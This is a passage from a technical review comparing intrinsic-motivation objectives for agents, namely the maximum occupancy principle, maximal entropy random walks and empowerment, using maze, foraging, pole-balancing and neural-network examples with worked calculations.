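As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the MOP agent in a deterministic maze turns into a process that physicists had already studied. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, studied a walker on a graph that treats whole paths, instead of single steps, as equally likely, and called this process the maximal entropy random walk. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The various facets of random walk entropy*, trace the mathematics to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory in 1948 and to work by William Parry in 1964.

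Represent the maze as a graph, with a node for each cell and a link for each passage, and suppose that all passages run both ways. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if cells $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the optimal values satisfy

$$e^{V_i}=\sum_j A_{ij}\,e^{\gamma V_j}.$$

The left side equals $e^{\gamma V_i}$ times $e^{(1-\gamma)V_i}$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the values grow without limit, but $(1-\gamma)V_i$ settles on the same number in every cell of a connected maze, namely the average entropy per step. Call this number $\ln\lambda$, and let $\psi_i$ be proportional to $e^{\gamma V_i}$. The equation becomes

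$$\lambda\psi_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\psi_j,$$

so $\psi$ is the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix and $\lambda$ its largest eigenvalue. The softmax policy becomes the rule that Burda and colleagues give for a step from $i$ to $j$:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\lambda}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a path of $t$ steps cancels every intermediate $\psi$ and leaves $\lambda^{-t}\,\psi_{\text{end}}/\psi_{\text{start}}$. All paths of the same length between the same two endpoints are therefore equally likely. The walk produces $\ln\lambda$ of entropy per step, and no process on the graph can produce more, because the number of paths of length $t$ grows like $\lambda^t$.

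If the agent can no longer push against walls, the 3 by 3 room has two two-step routes from the middle of the top wall to the middle of the right wall, one through the corner and one through the centre. An ordinary random walker takes the first with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/12, because more moves are available from the centre than from the corner. For this room $\lambda=2.83$, and the values of $\psi$ at the centre, the middle of a wall and a corner are in the ratio 2 to 1.41 to 1. The maximal entropy walker takes each route with probability 1/8. Its long-run share of steps in each cell is proportional to $\psi_i^2$, so it spends 25 per cent of its steps in the centre, compared with 17 per cent for the ordinary walker.

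Duda (2011), in *From Maximal Entropy Random Walk to quantum thermodynamics*, derives the same walk by counting paths. The walker picks at random one of the paths of length $l$ that start at its current position, takes the first step of that path, and repeats. An ordinary random walk is the case $l=1$, and the maximal entropy walk is the limit as $l$ grows.

Counting paths also shows how a very long horizon affects the choice at the junction of the example maze. Suppose the corridor takes five moves and pushes against walls again count. Ten moves after the doors, there are about a million paths through the room and 59,049 through the corridor and field. After 14 moves, there are 268 million through the room and 387 million through the field, and the field's lead grows with every further move. In variant B, an agent with a long enough horizon therefore takes the exit door, whatever the corridor's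 fixed length. In variant A, the corridor never yields more than one path, so the agent stays inside.

A leading eigenvector also determines the best policy for an agent that maximises average reward with an entropy term. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026), it belongs to a matrix that combines the environment's transitions, a default policy and the reward. A reward at the exit would change that matrix directly, but without one the exit can affect the walk only through the links around it.

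### Where the walker settles

On any graph where every node has the same number of links, the maximal entropy walk is identical to an ordinary random walk. In a maze where each cell has exactly three openings, an agent that maximises the entropy of its paths therefore wanders at random, and the position of the exit does not affect its choices.

Small irregularities change this greatly. Burda and colleagues took a 40 by 40 square grid whose opposite edges join up, and removed a small fraction of the links at random. An ordinary walker is barely affected, and in the long run visits a node with one missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. The maximal entropy walker ends up spending nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular patch with no missing links. With 10 per cent of the links missing, the formula in their 2010 review gives this patch a radius of about three nodes.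 On a large enough grid, any fixed fraction of missing links confines the walker, in any number of dimensions.

The explanation comes from quantum mechanics, where the lowest-energy state of a particle obeys an equation of the same form as the one for $\psi$. Each node with fewer links than the maximum acts as a small repulsive bump. The particle's energy is lowest in the largest and roundest space free of bumps, and $\psi^2$ is the probability of finding it at each point. In terms of paths, a small advantage per step compounds. An open chamber of 20 by 20 cells allows only 3 per cent more continuations per step than one of 10 by 10, but about 20 times as many paths over 100 steps.

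Burda and colleagues also drew shapes on a grid by hand. They kept all four links at each node inside the shapes but only three at each node outside. When they drew four circles of different sizes, the walker settled in the largest. When they drew four different shapes of equal area, it settled in the circle.

These grids are not mazes, but the same effect should appear in a maze with one large chamber. Corridor cells have two links and cells inside the chamber have four, a larger difference than in the hand-drawn patterns. The walker will spend most of its time in the chamber, mostly near the middle. It will therefore seem to have solved the maze if the exit leads into the chamber or if the chamber is the open ground outside, but it will seldom be at an exit at the end of a passage.

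Burda and colleagues compare an ordinary random walk with a maximal entropy walk in a simple corridor, a straight chain of 29 nodes. The ordinary walker spends 1.8 per cent of its time at a given end. The leading eigenvector gives about 0.07 per cent for the maximal entropy walker, roughly 25 times less. The ends affect the whole chain because every path that approaches a dead end has to turn back.

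The walker may also take a long time to reach the best region. Burda and colleagues describe it as settling first in a clear patch near its starting point, then moving to successively larger patches farther away. It stays in each patch for a while because few paths cross the cluttered ground between them. In a maze with several chambers, an observer who watched for a limited time could easily mistake the first chamber for the walker's goal.

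Evidence on search times also supports this, although it comes from networks in which a few nodes have very many links. *Mean first-passage time for maximal-entropy random walks in complex networks* (2014) reports that the maximal entropy walk takes longer on average than an ordinary random walk to reach a node picked at random or one with the fewest links. It reaches the best-connected nodes much sooner than it reaches those targets. An exit that an ordinary random walk is slow to find is therefore likely to take the maximal entropy walk even longer.

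The maximal entropy walk can also spread faster than the ordinary one. Burda and colleagues calculate that it spreads about 9 per cent faster on a regularly repeating lattice where half the nodes have eight links and half have four. The well-connected nodes occur throughout this lattice, so favouring them doesn't trap the walker in one place.

Maximising path entropy requires information that an agent in a maze may not have. An ordinary random walker needs to know only which passages lead out of its present cell, whereas $\psi$ depends on the whole graph. For this reason Duda treats the maximal entropy walk as a tool for an observer who wants to predict an object's motion with as few assumptions as possible, not as a rule the object itself could follow. MOP proposes it as a rule for the agent, so the agent must have or learn a model of the maze. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and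 Active Inference* (2026) extends MOP to agents that cannot observe their full state and must infer it from noisy observations. But an agent that can calculate the value of the field in variant B already knows the way there, so it could go to the exit on request, even in variant A, where its own objective keeps it inside.

### Entropy relative to a default policy

The preference for open places comes entirely from the number of actions available in each state. If the agent had nine actions in every cell, including the exit, and most of them duplicated one another, an even choice among them would have entropy $\ln 9$ everywhere. Every state would then have the same value, and the agent would take each door half the time in both variants.

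A common change to the formula has the same effect. Many reinforcement learning methods measure how far a policy departs from a default policy $\pi_0$, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the default is an even choice among the actions available in each state, the intrinsic reward becomes

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(A\mid s)-\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of available actions. The subtracted term cancels exactly what the agent would have gained from having more of them. The reward is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the agent chooses evenly. An agent that chooses evenly everywhere therefore has a value of zero in every state, which no policy can beat. It is a plain random walker. At the junction it takes each door with probability one half, whether the exit leads to a field or to a state it can never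 leave.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated grid world where agents must find food. The agent with the KL objective died very quickly because it had no preference for living states over dead ones. The two objectives look almost interchangeable when an extrinsic reward drives behaviour and entropy only keeps it varied. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, adds action entropy to such a reward. With the reward set to zero, it becomes MOP with $\beta=0$, which is how the researchers trained their simulated quadruped. Had they used entropy relative to an even choice among the available actions, every state would have had the same value, including the one in which the robot has fallen over.

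One version of the relative objective keeps the preference for open places. Its default policy chooses evenly among the same nine moves in every state, including states where most of them are impossible. The reward at every step is then $H(A\mid s)-\ln 9$, which is the MOP reward minus a constant, so the agent behaves exactly as it does under MOP. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention this option but find it hard to justify, because the default policy includes moves that the agent cannot make.

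Subtracting a constant is also safe only if the agent keeps receiving the reduced reward after it reaches the exit. Many programs simply end the episode at the exit. In variant A, the exit would then be worth 0, while every step in the room would give a reward of $\ln 4-\ln 9$, or $-0.81$. In variant B, each step in the field gives $\ln 9-\ln 9=0$, so the two exits have the same value and the agent behaves identically in both variants. With a corridor of three moves, it now leaves through variant A's exit with probability 0.87 instead of 4 in a million.

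## Whether survival conditions amount to a reward

A designer who sets the value of ending an episode can make an agent seek an exit it would otherwise avoid. The designer can also make a place matter indirectly by making the agent's survival depend on it. In the simulations of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent that runs out of energy enters an absorbing state, which it can prevent only by eating. The agents head for food when they need it, although they receive no reward for eating. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not require an extrinsic reward. This conclusion depends on the claim that the rules about energy and death are not themselves a form of reward.

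### Four rooms with food

The first simulation takes place in four rooms of 5 by 5 cells, joined by narrow openings, with food in the corner of each room farthest from the openings. The agent can step in eight directions or stay put, but it cannot choose to walk into a wall. Every step uses one unit of energy, and a step on a food cell adds a fixed amount, up to a maximum of 100. Once its energy reaches zero, the agent can never act again. With 104 locations and 101 energy levels, there are 10,504 states, few enough to compute the optimal policy exactly.

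For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. To break ties, they added a bonus for reaching food, 100,000 times smaller than the survival reward. Since a pure reward maximiser would behave almost identically every time, they also made this agent pick a random action on 45 per cent of its steps, a share they chose to try to match the MOP agent's lifespan.

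Over 50,000 steps, the MOP agent used all four rooms, and it visited every location unless each meal supplied very little energy. The rewarded agent spent most of its time around one food source. A random walker starved before it had explored much of the space.

The MOP agent's movements varied when it had plenty of energy, but with five units left it went to nearby food with almost no variation. This follows from the softmax policy. If one action leads to a meal and is worth 10 nats more than another, the agent takes the other about once in 22,000 times. When the agent has just enough energy to reach the food, every detour ends in the absorbing state, so moving toward the food is worth much more. After a meal, most actions lead to similar futures, and the agent again chooses among them more evenly.

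Food is therefore a temporary destination. Apart from the food, the corner where it is located offers the agent nothing, because it allows four actions while the middle of a room allows nine. With unlimited energy, the same agent would have a reason to avoid corners.

### A cat, a pole and a robot

In the second simulation, a "mouse" maximises the entropy of its future actions while a "cat" chases it. The mouse has a small home that the cat cannot enter, but the only food is outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. The mouse often drew the cat towards itself and then ran around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when its energy was full, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving.

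The comparison mouse again received 1 for each step alive, but it could act randomly on only 6 per cent of its steps, since a single mistake next to the cat is fatal. It too survived by circling the obstacle. Up to 90 per cent of its circuits were clockwise, whereas the MOP mouse circled in each direction about equally often.

In the third simulation, a cart balances a pole. The run ends in an absorbing state if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The MOP agent swung the pole from side to side across much of the permitted range, while the agent with the survival reward held it nearly upright, as far as possible from failure. The survival reward did better by the usual goal of this task, which is to keep the pole upright.

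The last case is the simulated four-legged robot, now with a store of energy and a single food source. It starts with 200 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 25 when it comes close enough to the food. The MOP robot went directly to the food, then made long random excursions. It reached the food sooner than the robots given a survival reward, even though its routes varied more. One of the five rewarded robots often failed to reach the food, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

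These comparisons show that MOP produces more varied behaviour than a survival reward with random errors mixed in. They are less informative about whether MOP produces goals without a reward, because the rewarded agents also found food and avoided the cat. The agents differ mainly in where they act randomly. The rewarded agent makes random moves at the same rate everywhere, including beside the cat, while the MOP agent varies its behaviour where it is safe to do so.

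### When the food may be gone

In all of these simulations the agent knows the state of its world, but in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (September 2026), it knows only part of that state. Two food sources sit in opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid, and at each step each source has a 20 per cent chance of switching between full and empty. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. Elsewhere it relies on a belief that drifts back towards the long-run average. It can store up to 30 units of energy, and a meal supplies 15.

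Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared MOP with active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reach states it is built to prefer and to make informative observations. Their active inference agent prefers all living states equally and gives starvation a very low preference. A precision setting determines how consistently it takes the action it rates best. They also tested an agent that maximises empowerment, meaning its influence over what it will observe five steps later.

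The MOP agent moved between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, more than the active inference agent did at any precision. The fairest comparison is at a precision of 0.8, where the two agents' policies were about equally random and their lifespans were similar:

| | MOP | Active inference, precision 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
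| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Higher precision made the active inference agent live longer but explore less. At a precision of 0.5, it lived for 539 steps on average and typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells. At a precision of 10, it lived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one source. That source is the safest place and the only place where the agent learns anything, so it has little reason to leave. The empowerment agent also settled near one source. The other source is eight moves away, beyond the agent's five-step horizon, and each extra step of planning multiplies the number of action sequences by five.

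As in the four rooms, the MOP agent's behaviour depended on its energy. Above about 15 units it roamed and switched sources, and below that it headed for food. The active inference agent also became less random as its energy fell, so becoming more purposeful when hungry is not specific to MOP. However, the MOP agent survived while ranging more widely than the active inference agent did at any precision.

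### The argument that goals need no reward

The MOP agent gets no score for eating, yet it goes straight to food when its energy is low. If this counts as pursuing a goal, an agent can pursue a goal without a reward.

The behaviour is real, but the claim that nobody specified what matters is weak. The designer decided that the agent has energy, that each step uses some, that only certain cells restore it, and that an agent without energy has one action left. If the designer moved the food to another corner, the hungry agent would go there instead. For the four-legged robot, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues even included the food source's position in the agent's observations.

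The formula for action entropy makes the point more exactly. Rearranging the expression for entropy relative to a default policy gives

$$H(A\mid s)=\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is an even choice among the available actions. The first term depends only on the state. It does not change with the agent's policy or with anything it has learned, which makes it mathematically the same kind of quantity as an extrinsic reward. The second term is a penalty for departing from random choice.

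In the grid with two uncertain food sources, a living agent always has five actions, because moving into the edge leaves it in place, and a dead agent has one. The first term is therefore $\ln 5$, or 1.61, at every step while the agent is alive and 0 after it dies. Apart from its scale, this is the survival reward that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their comparison agents. In this grid, a MOP agent is equivalent to a survival-rewarded agent with an added preference for acting at random. In the four rooms, the first term also differs between positions beside walls and open floor, but it still drops to zero at death.

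Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave one agent a reward for food plus a bonus for action entropy, and found that it ate less often as they increased the weight on entropy. A MOP agent with no food reward also ate less often as they increased its maximum store of energy, and the two curves looked much alike. The researchers conclude that the reward is unnecessary. But the result also supports the interpretation that survival conditions amount to a reward, because a designer can adjust how strongly a MOP agent pursues food by changing the size of its energy store, much as another designer would adjust a reward.

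The designer's choice of what to include in the state can have a similar effect. In another of their simulations, which has no energy or death, an agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. With no weight on state entropy, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When state entropy counted as much as action entropy, it left the fence open almost all the time, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. The agent did this because the state includes the pet's location, so the pet's wandering adds to the agent's own score. If the designer had left the pet out of the state, the agent would have had no such reason to free it.

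### Replies

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that food matters to the agent only as a means to path occupancy, which they consider an animal's one permanent objective. Drives such as thirst arise when something threatens that objective, and they produce goals, such as walking to one of two wells. Once the animal has drunk, the goal and the drive disappear, but the objective remains. A single objective avoids the infinite regress that arises in a theory with many separate rewards, which needs something to decide which reward is active, then something to decide that, and so on.

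This is a good argument for having one objective, but it doesn't favour path entropy over survival. A single reward for staying alive would also stop the regress and make food a means to an end. Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention survival as another possible overarching objective.

"Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space" also argues that no reward could replace the terminal states in the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). If death carried an infinitely negative reward, the agent would follow a deterministic policy that kept it as far from danger as possible, whereas a MOP agent spreads out over all the safe paths. In the pole-balancing example, the first kind of agent holds the pole upright, while the MOP agent lets it swing. But the argument only rules out using a reward alone. A finite reward for each living step, combined with a penalty for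 departing from random choice, produces the MOP policy exactly.

According to Kiefer, the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit in active inference, because the designer writes down which states the agent prefers. In MOP it is implicit in the designer's division of the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states. Without this division, Kiefer argues, a MOP agent should find death attractive, because entropy rises as a body disperses. The agent avoids death only because the formula includes the choices of an intact agent but not what happens to its remains.

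In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's 2026 experiments, the behavior of an active inference agent depended heavily on the penalty they set for being dead. With a penalty of zero, the agent rated near-starvation above a full store, except at high precision. A penalty of 1,382 would match the one-in-a-million preference they had given to starvation, but it made the agent cautious and repetitive. They chose 100, which let the agent both survive and explore. MOP has no such penalty to tune, which is a practical advantage, but its designer still makes a choice by specifying that a dead agent has only one action.

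The objection that survival conditions amount to a reward may not be serious for a theory of animal behaviour. Mice die without food whether or not anyone specifies it, so a theory can take that as given and predict what a mouse will do. But leaving a maze keeps an agent alive only if somebody designs the task that way.

### Food at the exit

Suppose a designer gives the agent in variant B of the example maze a battery that loses one unit per move, and places food only at the exit and throughout the field. An agent that reaches the field can then keep its battery charged indefinitely. The corridor is six moves long and $\gamma=0.9$, as in one of the earlier calculations.

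If the agent has $e$ battery units left after passing through a door, it can make $e$ more choices in the room before it dies, and these choices are worth $13.86\,(1-0.9^e)$. The start of the corridor is worth 11.68 if the battery lasts the six moves and 0 otherwise.

| Energy left after the door | Value of the room | Probability of the exit door |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.68 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 6.50 | 0.99 |
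| 10 | 9.03 | 0.92 |
| 17 | 11.55 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 13.28 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 13.86 | 0.12 |

A hungry agent may choose the exit even when the layout stays the same. An agent with 10 units left almost always goes to the exit, while one with 5 cannot reach it and makes its last few choices in the room. An agent with 30 units usually picks the room too, even though the door is one-way and it will starve there. At this discount factor, a choice 30 moves away counts for only 4 per cent of one now, so the agent's choices favour survival only when starvation would come within its horizon.

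Now suppose that the only food is in the exit cell, and there is plenty of it. The hungry agent goes to the exit and eats, then wanders off into the field and comes back when its energy runs low. The four-legged robot did much the same around its food source, and the thirsty mice usually went back to exploring after a drink. The agent exceeds the weakest standard of success because it reaches the exit reliably and not just by chance. But it doesn't stay there, so most people wouldn't say it had solved the maze.

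The designer could try to hold the agent at the exit by making the food barely sufficient. Suppose each step on the exit cell restores exactly the one unit that the step costs, and the agent has one unit left. It can stay put and live, or choose any of the eight other moves and die. A survival reward alone would keep it there forever. For the MOP agent, the value $V$ of this situation satisfies

$$V=\ln\big(8+e^{0.9V}\big),$$

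which gives $V=3.34$ and a 28 per cent chance of walking away at every step. Even at $\gamma=0.99$ the chance is about 5 per cent per step, so the agent lasts for roughly 20 steps. A life with only one safe action generates almost no entropy, and the MOP agent gains little by prolonging it. Survival conditions can bring the agent to the exit again and again, but they cannot make it value standing still there.

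Survival conditions could, however, help get the agent to the exit on request. If an operator partly drained the battery, the agent would return to the food, provided it knew the route and had enough energy left. This works only for places where the designer has already put food.

### Tools and neural activity

An object can matter to a MOP agent for reasons other than survival. *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, a workshop abstract, describes agents in navigation tasks that approach objects to play with them, or use them as tools to reach larger regions of space. The explanation is the same as for the field in variant B. An object raises the value of nearby states if it adds actions or opens the way to places with more of them. A key to a locked exit could attract the agent for this reason if the exit led to open ground, but not if it led to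 an absorbing state.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, in *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks* (2024), applied MOP to a simulated network of 100 neurons with fixed random connections. At each step, a controller chooses one of 256 patterns of input current. It maximises the entropy of its future choices while avoiding activity patterns that the researchers defined as terminal.

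In one experiment, the terminal states were those in which the network's total activity used too much energy. The controller learned to keep the activity varied and close to the energy limit, and its choices became less random as the activity approached that limit. A controller with a survival reward instead used mostly inhibitory currents, which nearly silenced the network and kept its activity far enough from the limit that random errors could do no harm.

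In another experiment, the run ended if the activity of either of two chosen neurons left a narrow range. The two activities filled a square when plotted against each other, while the activity of the other neurons varied much more widely. The researchers then defined six shapes, including a circle, a plus sign and a heart, and gave the controller a signal indicating which one applied. It learned to fill each shape, though some were harder than others.

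The researchers' role in setting the task is especially clear here. The controller fills a heart because they wrote the equation of a heart and ended the run whenever the activity crossed it. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge this when they describe the tasks as "indirectly defined by the structure of terminal states". They see this as an advantage, because terminal states specify only what an agent should avoid and leave it free to do everything else.

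That freedom is useful when many outcomes are acceptable, as with a robot that must not fall over. It is less useful when the agent must reach one particular place, such as a maze exit. A designer could make every region except the exit lethal, and the agent would then move around within the remaining safe region. A smaller region would offer fewer choices, and in a single safe cell the agent would have as little choice as the agent with barely enough food.

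## Empowerment: control over what happens next

The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) gives an agent credit for a choice even when it changes nothing, such as which wall to push against in a corner. Empowerment counts only the differences an agent can make and then perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposed it as a measure of how good a situation is for an agent with no particular task. Their examples include money, high rank in a group of chimpanzees and many legal moves in Othello, all of which are useful before the agent has decided what to do with them.

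### Definition and calculation

The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

$A_1,\dots,A_n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that the agent fixes in advance, and $S_n$ is what its sensors register after the last one. In the example maze, the agent senses its own position, so $S_n$ is the cell where it ends up. The formula gives the maximum mutual information between the action sequence and $S_n$ over all ways of choosing the sequence. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading.

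Empowerment describes what the agent could do from $s$, and the agent need not behave in the way that achieves the maximum. In most experiments, the agent acts greedily by calculating the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moving to the one with the highest value.

In a deterministic world the calculation reduces to counting. The mutual information here is the entropy of the final state minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so the second entropy is zero. The first is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by choosing one sequence for each state and picking evenly among them. If $R_n(s)$ is the set of states it can be in after exactly $n$ moves, then

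$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2|R_n(s)|.$$

From a corner of the example room, the agent can end up in three cells after one move, counting the corner itself. Its empowerment there is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, slightly more than the 1.5 bits it would get by choosing among its four moves with equal probability.

When actions have uncertain results, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate empowerment. It first gives every action sequence the same probability and computes the average distribution of outcomes. It then measures how far each sequence's outcomes differ from that average, raises the probability of the distinctive sequences and lowers the others. This changes the average, so the algorithm repeats these steps until the result settles. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example with 100 actions, 99 of which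 lead to one state and the last to another. An agent that picks evenly among them gets only 0.08 bits of control. The algorithm raises the last action's probability to one half and arrives at 1 bit, the right value for two outcomes. Two actions with partly overlapping outcomes count as between one option and two.

Noise alone does not produce empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two entropies as a reward for variety in the next state and a penalty for variety that the agent's action does not explain. If every move in a room sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell, its empowerment there would be zero. A MOP agent with a positive state weight could still favour the same room.

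### The example maze

Suppose the exit is $d=3$ moves from the first cell of the corridor. At the junction, a greedy agent compares the centre of the room with the first cell of the corridor.

| Moves ahead, $n$ | Room, centre | Room, corner | Corridor, variant A | Corridor, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.17 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.17 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
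| 4 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 | 3.17 bits |
| 5 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 | 4.64 bits |

From the centre, the agent can reach all nine cells of the room within two moves, and a longer horizon adds no more. In the corridor, it has only one possible position after each of the first three moves, so its empowerment is zero. In variant B, it can reach nine cells in the field after a fourth move, the same number as in the room, and 25 after a fifth. The agent therefore takes the exit door only if it looks at least five moves ahead, two more than the length of the corridor. In variant A, it prefers the room at every horizon because an absorbing state allows only one future.

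The same rule, $n\geq d+2$, holds for a corridor of any length. If the corridor is 20 moves long, empowerment needs a horizon of 22 moves, while the path entropy behind a causal entropic force needs about 46. Path entropy needs the longer horizon because the number of paths through the room keeps growing with the horizon, while the number of cells in it stays fixed.

The agent's behaviour after it passes through the door also depends on the horizon. At $n=2$, an agent in the room moves back and forth between the centre and the middle of a wall, because the centre has the highest value but the agent cannot stand still there. At $n=4$ or more, all nine cells have the same value, so no move is better than another. Cells deep inside the field also have equal values, so an agent that leaves the maze has no reason to stop at the exit.

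### Boxes and mazes

On an infinite grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues calculated that it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ moves. Its five-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. Adding an immovable box slightly lowered empowerment nearby by blocking some routes. When the agent could push the box, empowerment nearby rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end up in the same cell with the box in different places.

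This increase vanished when the agent's sensors no longer included the box's position. The agent could still push the box but could no longer tell the results apart, so the map of empowerment was flat again. As with MOP, whether an object attracts the agent depends on what the designer chose to include.

Klyubin and colleagues also mapped empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step empowerment depends only on the walls around a cell and ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so an agent could reach about 23 cells in ten moves from the worst cell and about 85 from the best. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells. The relation was rough, but it shows that empowerment calculated over only ten moves contained some information about the layout of the whole maze.

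The maze had no exit, and no agent walked through it in the experiment. A greedy agent would head for a well-connected place near the middle, but maze exits are usually on the outside. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a maze goal can be anywhere and that empowerment will not find it. They argue that a central position is still the best place to wait for an unknown goal, as a goalkeeper waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty. In the example room, a randomly chosen cell is on average 1.33 moves from the centre and 2 moves from a corner. Empowerment is therefore more useful for preparing an agent to reach an exit it is later given than for finding the exit itself.

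Even the link with centrality has exceptions. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a pushable box beyond the agent's horizon. The box makes some distant states much better connected, but it does not affect the agent's calculation until the agent happens to come close enough. The corridor in variant B hides the field from a short-sighted agent in the same way. Salge and colleagues suggest that a local calculation is a good guide to a whole environment only if the environment is fairly uniform.

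### Balancing a pole

Empowerment has done better on balancing tasks. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and they calculated its empowerment as its control over the pole's angle ten actions later. Once the pole leaned beyond a critical angle, it fell whatever the agent did, so empowerment was zero. An agent that greedily maximized empowerment kept the pole up, although nothing in the calculation identified upright as the goal.

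A pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. But the cart's physics prevented the agent from pushing the pole into those states, so the highest empowerment it could sustain came from balancing the pole upright.

Jung and colleagues tested more difficult versions of the task. In one, a pendulum hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build energy. With five possible torques and a horizon of three actions, the greedy agent swung the pendulum up and held it there, in nearly the same way as a controller optimised for that goal. It also kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions.

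In the most difficult task, a two-link gymnast had to swing up into a handstand using only a motor at the hips. The agent succeeded, but the researchers had given it a "balance" action from a standard controller that they designed around the handstand position. This action is of little use in other positions. For each task, they also chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. The agent had no reward for reaching the goal, but the researchers used knowledge of the goal to set the gymnast's actions and the horizons.

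In another experiment, the empowerment agent had to learn the pendulum's physics as it went. It settled into swinging up and balancing after 3 episodes. R-MAX, a reinforcement learning method given an explicit penalty for being away from the goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space, but then performed somewhat better. R-MAX was slower partly because it had to visit each part of its grid, whereas the empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that generalises from few examples. R-MAX also had to discover where the goal was, because the penalty was the same everywhere except in a tiny region around it. An intrinsic criterion that happens to lead towards the goal can help more early on than a reward the agent rarely encounters.

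### Why unstable positions score highly

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains these results by how much a system amplifies small pushes. After a small push, gravity pulls an upright pendulum further from its starting position but pulls a hanging one back. If a frictionless pendulum is one metre long with its weight at the end, the same brief push moves it 2.3 times as far in half a second when it starts upright as when it starts hanging. An agent with weak motors can therefore reach a wider range of positions from the top.

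To calculate this for any system, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent's actions are weak, so that the effect of each push is proportional to its size. They collect these effects in a matrix that relates every action to every later state. The matrix has independent directions, each with a strength $\rho_i$, and the agent divides a limited total power $P$ among them:

$$\mathcal{C}=\max_{\sigma_i\geq 0,\;\sum_i\sigma_i=P}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i).$$

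Here $\sigma_i$ is the power given to direction $i$. The best division gives more power to directions that the system amplifies more, and none to directions where the amplification is too weak to justify using any. This method replaces the search over action sequences with standard matrix calculations, which makes small time steps practical. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, applies the same method to agents in groups and adds a matrix that selects which parts of the future state each agent tries to control.

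Tiomkin and colleagues obtain a family of measures, called generalised empowerment, by changing when the actions stop and when the observations begin. Ordinary empowerment relates a series of actions to one final state. If the agent controls only the first action but observes the whole path that follows, the result is a "kicked" version of the causal entropic force. Unlike the original force, this version ignores variety that the agent did not cause. A third member of the family measures how fast the effect of a single push grows over a very long time.

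The kicked version also avoids Kappen's objection that path entropy is the same everywhere when the random jolts are uniform, because the agent observes the path through imperfect sensors. With perfect sensors and constant jolts, the first step after a push would contain all the path's information about that push, so every position would score the same if the push had the same immediate effect at each. With imperfect sensors, a push whose effect grows is easier to detect than one whose effect fades.

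In simulations, all three versions swung up a pendulum and balanced it. The swing-up took 10 to 13 seconds, although the agent looked only half a second ahead. This worked because empowerment rises on the way to the top, so the agent could get there by following small increases. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart.

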